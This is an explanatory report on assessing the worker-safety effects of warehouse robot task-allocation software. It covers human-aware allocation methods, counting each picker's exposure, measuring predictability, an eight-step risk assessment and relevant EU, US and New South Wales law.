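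Suppose robot A can reach the first of two jobs in 10 seconds and the second in 35, while robot B needs 30 and 50 seconds. Sending A to the first job and B to the second takes 60 seconds of driving in total, but B drives for 50. The opposite assignment takes 65 seconds in total, but neither robot drives for more than 35. Software that minimises total time picks the first option, and software that minimises the longest trip picks the second. Neither rule accounts for pickers working on the route.

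### Two methods for warehouses with people

Kazemi Eskeri, Kyrki and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Human-Aware Task Allocation for Multi-Robot Systems in Shared Environments*, include people in the cost. Their method, HATA, uses records of where people have walked to estimate how likely someone is to be in each small square of the floor at a given time of day. It then adds up two quantities along each robot's route:

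cost = sum of (1.15 × distance + 0.95 × probability of meeting a person)

The researchers chose the two weights in simulation so that the method's score would match travel time. The method therefore accounts for people only to the extent that they delay the robots. If a route past four pickers takes 30 seconds, including any waiting, and an empty route takes 32, the method will tend to prefer the route past the pickers. The route planner avoids squares where the probability of meeting someone is above a threshold, but the strictest threshold tested was 55%.

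Kazemi Eskeri and colleagues tested HATA in simulation, using up to 15 robots and the recorded movements of people in an Osaka shopping mall. Robots finished their jobs up to 26% sooner than with a method that considered only route length, and spent up to 53% less time waiting for people or other robots. Less waiting may mean fewer encounters with people, but the researchers did not count encounters. The simulation always gave people right of way, and the recorded people could not react to the robots, so the results are not evidence about collisions.

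The paper also shows why an assessor should check what the software minimises. It says the goal is to keep the largest cost for any robot as low as possible, but it assigns jobs with the Hungarian algorithm, which in its usual form minimises the total cost. In the example with robots A and B, these two goals lead to opposite assignments.

*CARVS* assigns jobs to robots so that as many as possible are completed. Its only information about people is a signal that someone is loading or unloading a robot, because most warehouses do not track where their workers are. The simulation counts collisions between robots but does not treat people as obstacles, and the simulated workers get out of the robots' way, so a robot could not hit a person however badly *CARVS* assigned the jobs.

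| | HATA | *CARVS* |
|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Short travel times | Many completed jobs |
| Data about people | Where people usually walk | Whether someone is loading or unloading a robot |
| Collisions with people | People always have right of way | Left out of the model |
| Meetings counted for each person | No | No |
| Pace of work and lifting | No | No |

Some of the methods *CARVS* uses to reduce congestion could also make robots harder to predict. It sends an empty robot to a randomly chosen first job so that robots do not all gather near the packing stations. It swaps jobs between robots that are in each other's way, and replans all the routes whenever a robot starts or finishes loading or the list of jobs changes. If it cannot find a plan within a second, every robot stands still until the next step. A picker might be safer in a less crowded aisle or might be surprised by a robot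 whose job has just changed, and the number of completed jobs does not show which effect is larger.

### Counting meetings person by person

A policy that steers robots away from busy places may send them to quiet aisles, where the few people present meet far more robots. Suppose a picker in the example warehouse "meets" a robot when it comes within five metres, and one meeting in ten becomes a close pass. At first, each of the 25 pickers meets 20 robots an hour. After an update, 20 pickers each meet 12 robots an hour and the other five each meet 52.

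| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Total meetings an hour | 500 | 500 |
| Average for each picker | 20 | 20 |
| Median picker | 20 | 12 |
| Most exposed pickers | 20 | 52 |
| Share of meetings involving the five most exposed | 20% | 52% |

The site still has 50 close passes an hour, so it meets the limit in its safety case. The median worker's exposure has fallen by 40%, but five people now have 2.6 times as many close passes as before. If every pass is equally risky, those five can expect about half of all the missed detections.

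Penalising the sum of the squares of each picker's hourly meetings would help prevent this. That sum would rise from 10,000 to 16,400, so the policy would score better by spreading the meetings more evenly. Penalising the total number of meetings would not work, because the total has not changed. A large enough gain in speed can still outweigh a penalty, so the operator also needs a fixed limit on meetings for each person.

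If the pickers rotated so that each spent a fifth of their shifts in the busy positions, everyone would average 20 meetings an hour again. That might be enough to address harm that builds up over months, but the busy positions would be just as crowded, and somebody would still be working in them on every shift.

Counting each person's meetings requires tracking people, which can itself cause stress, especially if managers also use the data to judge performance. The radio tags in the example warehouse could report totals under a code instead of a name, and the employer could agree not to use the totals for discipline. But with only five people in the busy aisles, colleagues could easily guess which code belonged to whom.

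### Measuring predictability

In *Algorithmic management and human-centered task design* (2024), Röttgen, Herbig and colleagues define predictability as being able to foresee future tasks, changes or problems. They regard it as good for workers' health because it lets people plan instead of only reacting. Their paper is theoretical and does not propose a way to measure predictability in a warehouse.

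*Entropy*, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, is one candidate. If p is the probability of each aisle a picker might go to next, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

If four aisles are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which one comes next. If one aisle has a probability of 85% and the other three have 5% each, the entropy is about 0.85 bits.

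Lower entropy is not always safer. A picker who does 60 jobs an hour under the second pattern will go somewhere other than the usual aisle about nine times an hour, and she may have stopped checking. A picker with four equally likely aisles knows she has to look.

The calculation also has to account for what pickers know. If the jobs always go through aisles A, B, C and D in that order, each aisle is equally common and the simple formula gives 2 bits, but anyone who knows the pattern can predict the next aisle with certainty. The assessor should therefore calculate the entropy of the next aisle given the current one and anything shown on the picker's handset.

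Two further measures cover what entropy leaves out. *Notice time* is the time between the picker learning about a job and the job starting. The *reassignment rate* is the share of announced jobs that the software later changes. A picker with 2 bits of entropy, 30 seconds' notice and no reassignments may find the work easier to follow than one with 0.85 bits whose jobs change as she reaches the shelf.

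Longer notice can also increase reassignments. The policy in the example warehouse recomputes its decisions every ten seconds. If each round has a 5% chance of changing a particular job, a job announced on the handset 30 seconds ahead has a 14% chance of changing before it starts, and one announced a minute ahead has a 26% chance. The simplest remedy is to stop changing a job once the picker has seen it, except in an emergency, and accept that some orders will take longer.

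The same measures work for robots. An assessor could measure the entropy of a robot's next turn, how long its lamp flashes before it turns, and how often it does something other than what the lamp signalled. These figures describe how predictable the robot is, but nobody has established which values keep people safe.

### An assessment in eight steps

The European Union's *Council Directive of 12 June 1989* (1989), usually called the Framework Directive, sets out employers' general safety duties. It does not mention algorithms, so an employer has to work out how those duties apply to an allocation policy. In the list below, "law" marks steps that the Directive requires, at least in general terms, and "proposal" marks steps suggested for this kind of system.

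1. List the hazards that assignments create (law). These include too many robots in one aisle, a robot that turns back towards a picker, a long run of heavy lifts, and jobs that arrive too fast for people to recover between them.
2. Map exposure by person and place (partly law). The Directive says the risk assessment must cover groups of workers who face particular risks. Counting each picker's meetings with robots, aisle by aisle, is a proposal.
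3. Set limits on pace and crowding (partly law). Employers must adapt work to the individual, with a view to alleviating work at a "predetermined work-rate", but the Directive gives no figures. Numerical limits are a proposal.
4. Replay peaks and faults (proposal). The assessor runs the policy on the busiest days' orders, then repeats the test with an aisle blocked, several robots out of action or the planning software too slow to respond.
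5. Consult workers (law). The Directive requires consultation on the planning and introduction of new technology, so this has to begin before the employer chooses a system.
6. Run a trial (proposal). The employer starts with a few robots and adds more in stages. Training people on the new technology beforehand is a legal duty.
7. Monitor (partly law). Employers must keep a list of accidents that leave someone unfit for work for more than three working days. Monitoring exposure, pace and predictability is a proposal.
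8. Reassess after each update (partly law). Employers must be alert to changing circumstances and adjust their safety measures. Repeating the exposure counts for every new software version is a proposal.

Standards also support the first and last steps. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) says the first part of its mobile-robot standard treats risk assessment as a process to repeat.

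No formula gives a safe pace for the third step, so an employer could start with the exposure levels under the previous system and require a good reason for exceeding any of them. This would catch the update that raised five people's exposure, but it would allow unsafe levels if the previous system was already injuring people.

The period over which a limit applies matters too. A cap of 100 picks an hour would allow a policy to assign 100 picks in the first 40 minutes and none in the next 20, so the picker would work at a rate of 150 an hour for those 40 minutes. A limit of 25 picks in any 15 minutes would prevent that.

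As with recordings used to test the steering policy, a replay is accurate only until the new policy makes a different decision from the recorded one. After that, the assessor has to simulate the pickers' movements, including delays and shortcuts, and later check the simulation against the trial.

One shift with the full fleet is enough for the trial to reveal a large difference in exposure. At 20 meetings an hour, a picker meets robots about 160 times in an eight-hour shift, and chance typically changes that total by about 13. At 52 meetings an hour, the total is 416. A trial with five robots would be less informative, because an aisle that is clear with five robots may be blocked with 40.

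Consulting workers can reveal problems that none of these counts include, such as a corner where pickers cannot hear robots coming. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that telling workers about a system shortly before its installation gives them no real influence. They cite an experiment by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) in three German firms, where consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. Three firms are too few to generalize from, but the result is some evidence that consultation need not reduce output.

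### Whether control over work adds layers of protection

Engineers in the chemical industry use *layers of protection analysis* to judge whether a plant has enough barriers against an accident. As with duplicated relays, the calculation multiplies the failure rates of independent barriers. Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Protecting workers from Algorithmic Management*, propose applying this idea to software that manages people. They name four layers:

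- decision autonomy, such as being able to refuse or change an unsafe job;
- pace control, including taking breaks without a penalty;
- feedback transparency, meaning that workers can understand how the system evaluates them;
- loop presence, meaning that workers can appeal decisions and have a say in changes to the system.

An assessor would score each layer from 0 to 4 and add the scores. Lee and Yoon also want the assessor to flag any layer with a low score, because a total can hide a gap. Scores of 4, 4, 4 and 0 add up to 12, and so do four scores of 3, but in the first case one protection is missing. Lee and Yoon have not tested the procedure, and they say the scores and cut-offs still need calibration.

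The proposal is useful as a checklist, but its comparison with chemical plants is weaker than it looks. Lee and Yoon argue that the layers are independent because each blocks a different route to harm. Pace control, for example, prevents exhaustion, while decision autonomy prevents the helplessness of having to follow every instruction. But then each route has only one barrier, so if pace control fails, a good appeals procedure does not stop the picker from becoming exhausted. Multiplying the layers' failure probabilities to get a lower overall risk is valid only if the layers all guard against the same harm.

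Pace control and decision autonomy protect against some of the same harms. A picker whose back hurts could slow down or refuse the next heavy lift, and either might prevent an injury. But if the employer disciplines anyone who does fewer than 100 picks an hour, she risks discipline by doing either. A single change to the quota could therefore remove both protections without any change to the written rules.

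An employer could test whether the two safeguards, pausing work and refusing a job, fail together by checking shift records and anonymously asking pickers whether they felt able to pause or refuse. Suppose pickers could not pause on 100 of 500 shifts and could not refuse a job on 100. If the two failures were independent, both would occur on about 20 shifts. If the records showed both on 80 shifts, mostly before holidays, when pickers need the safeguards most, they would be failing together four times as often as expected.

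Lee and Yoon acknowledge that interactions between the layers need study. Until there is evidence about those interactions, an employer should not treat pace control and autonomy as two independent safeguards. A lifting cap written in conventional code is a better second layer, because it still works when a picker is afraid to refuse. Its protection also depends on whether managers can raise the cap on a busy day.

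### What European law requires of employers

Under the European Union's Framework Directive, which member states must put into national law, employers remain responsible for safety even if they hire outside experts. It also gives workers' safety representatives access to the risk assessment and lets workers appeal to the authorities if they think the protection is inadequate.

The Directive requires employers to consider a worker's health and safety capabilities when giving them a task, and this duty is hard to meet with automated allocation. A human supervisor might know that a picker has a bad knee and give her lighter work. The allocation policy can do this only if it has data about her health, which the employer may not be allowed to collect. It is safer to let her reduce her own work limit without giving a medical reason.

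The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires platforms to tell workers which main parameters an automated system uses and how important each one is. Platforms must provide this information before any change that affects working conditions, and must explain individual decisions on request. Every two years, they must evaluate how automated decisions affect people, with workers' representatives involved. According to Mondaq's *New EU directive impacting digital platforms and individuals working for them*, they must also assess and reduce the risks from automated systems.

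These rules would suit the example warehouse quite well, but they apply only to digital labour platforms, such as food delivery apps. An ordinary warehouse employer does not become one just by using an algorithm to assign work. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Even for platforms, an evaluation every two years is infrequent. A supplier that retrained its policy every month would release 24 versions between evaluations.

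The AI Act classes AI that allocates tasks based on people's individual behaviour or personal traits as high-risk. Employers who use such a system must arrange competent human oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and inform workers before using it. The high-risk obligations apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

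The wording could leave out the policy that exposes five pickers to 52 robots an hour. That policy probably allocates tasks by behaviour or traits if it gives more jobs to pickers who have worked fast in the past, but probably not if it gives each job to the nearest free picker. Aloisi and De Stefano also point out that some software for managing workers falls outside the Act's definition of AI. Hand-written rules could impose the same pace as a neural network without being subject to these duties.

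Data protection law leaves a similar gap, because a system can handle personal data correctly and still set unreasonable targets. Aloisi and De Stefano want the planned Quality Jobs Act to cover all sectors and technologies. They call for risk assessment before and during use, independent human review, and a duty to suspend harmful systems. The European Commission hoped to adopt its proposal for the act in early December 2026, but the proposal would create no duties until it became law.

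### American and Australian rules

American federal law has no specific rule on allocation software. The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The clause could cover a dangerously crowded aisle. It is harder to apply to a gradual increase in pace, since an inspector has to show that the hazard is serious and that the employer could feasibly reduce it. Congress repealed a federal ergonomics rule in 2001.

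Several states regulate warehouse quotas directly. California's law, in force since 2022, requires employers to describe each quota to workers in writing and forbids quotas that prevent people from taking breaks, using the toilet or following safety rules. It covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state, so a company that ran only the example warehouse would be exempt. New York, Minnesota, Washington and Oregon later passed similar laws.

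California's definition of a quota also requires that workers could face discipline or another penalty for missing it. An allocation policy can set a fast pace without a stated quota by sending pickers the next job as soon as they finish the last. Whether that counts as a quota may depend on whether pickers who fall behind could be penalized.

Voluntary standards cover some of what federal law does not. ANSI reports that Part 2 of the R15.08 series applies to fleets as well as single robots, and that the part for users came out in 2026. An employer could assess its robots under that standard without considering how the software divides lifting among the pickers.

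A law in New South Wales, Australia, addresses allocation more directly. It requires employers to ensure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that the "allocation of work by a digital work system" does not put workers' health and safety at risk (quoted in OHS Reps' *NSW Passes Digital Work Systems Act 2026*). The definition of a digital work system includes any algorithm, so the duty also covers software that does not learn. Ashurst, a law firm, reports that the bill passed on 12 February 2026 and received assent six days later. The allocation duty still had no start date on 28 May, according to Holding Redlich's *Managing the use of Digital Work Systems in government agencies* (2026).

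NSW Parliament's *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2026* (2026), in the version that went to the upper house, required employers to consider four risks: excessive workloads, excessive performance metrics, excessive surveillance and unlawful discrimination. It did not list crowding or sudden changes of job, although the general duty could cover them. The bill also let people with a safety entry permit, such as union officials, inspect a system they suspected did not comply with the law. An official would learn little from a neural network's weights, but could use the assignment log to count how many robots each picker had encountered.
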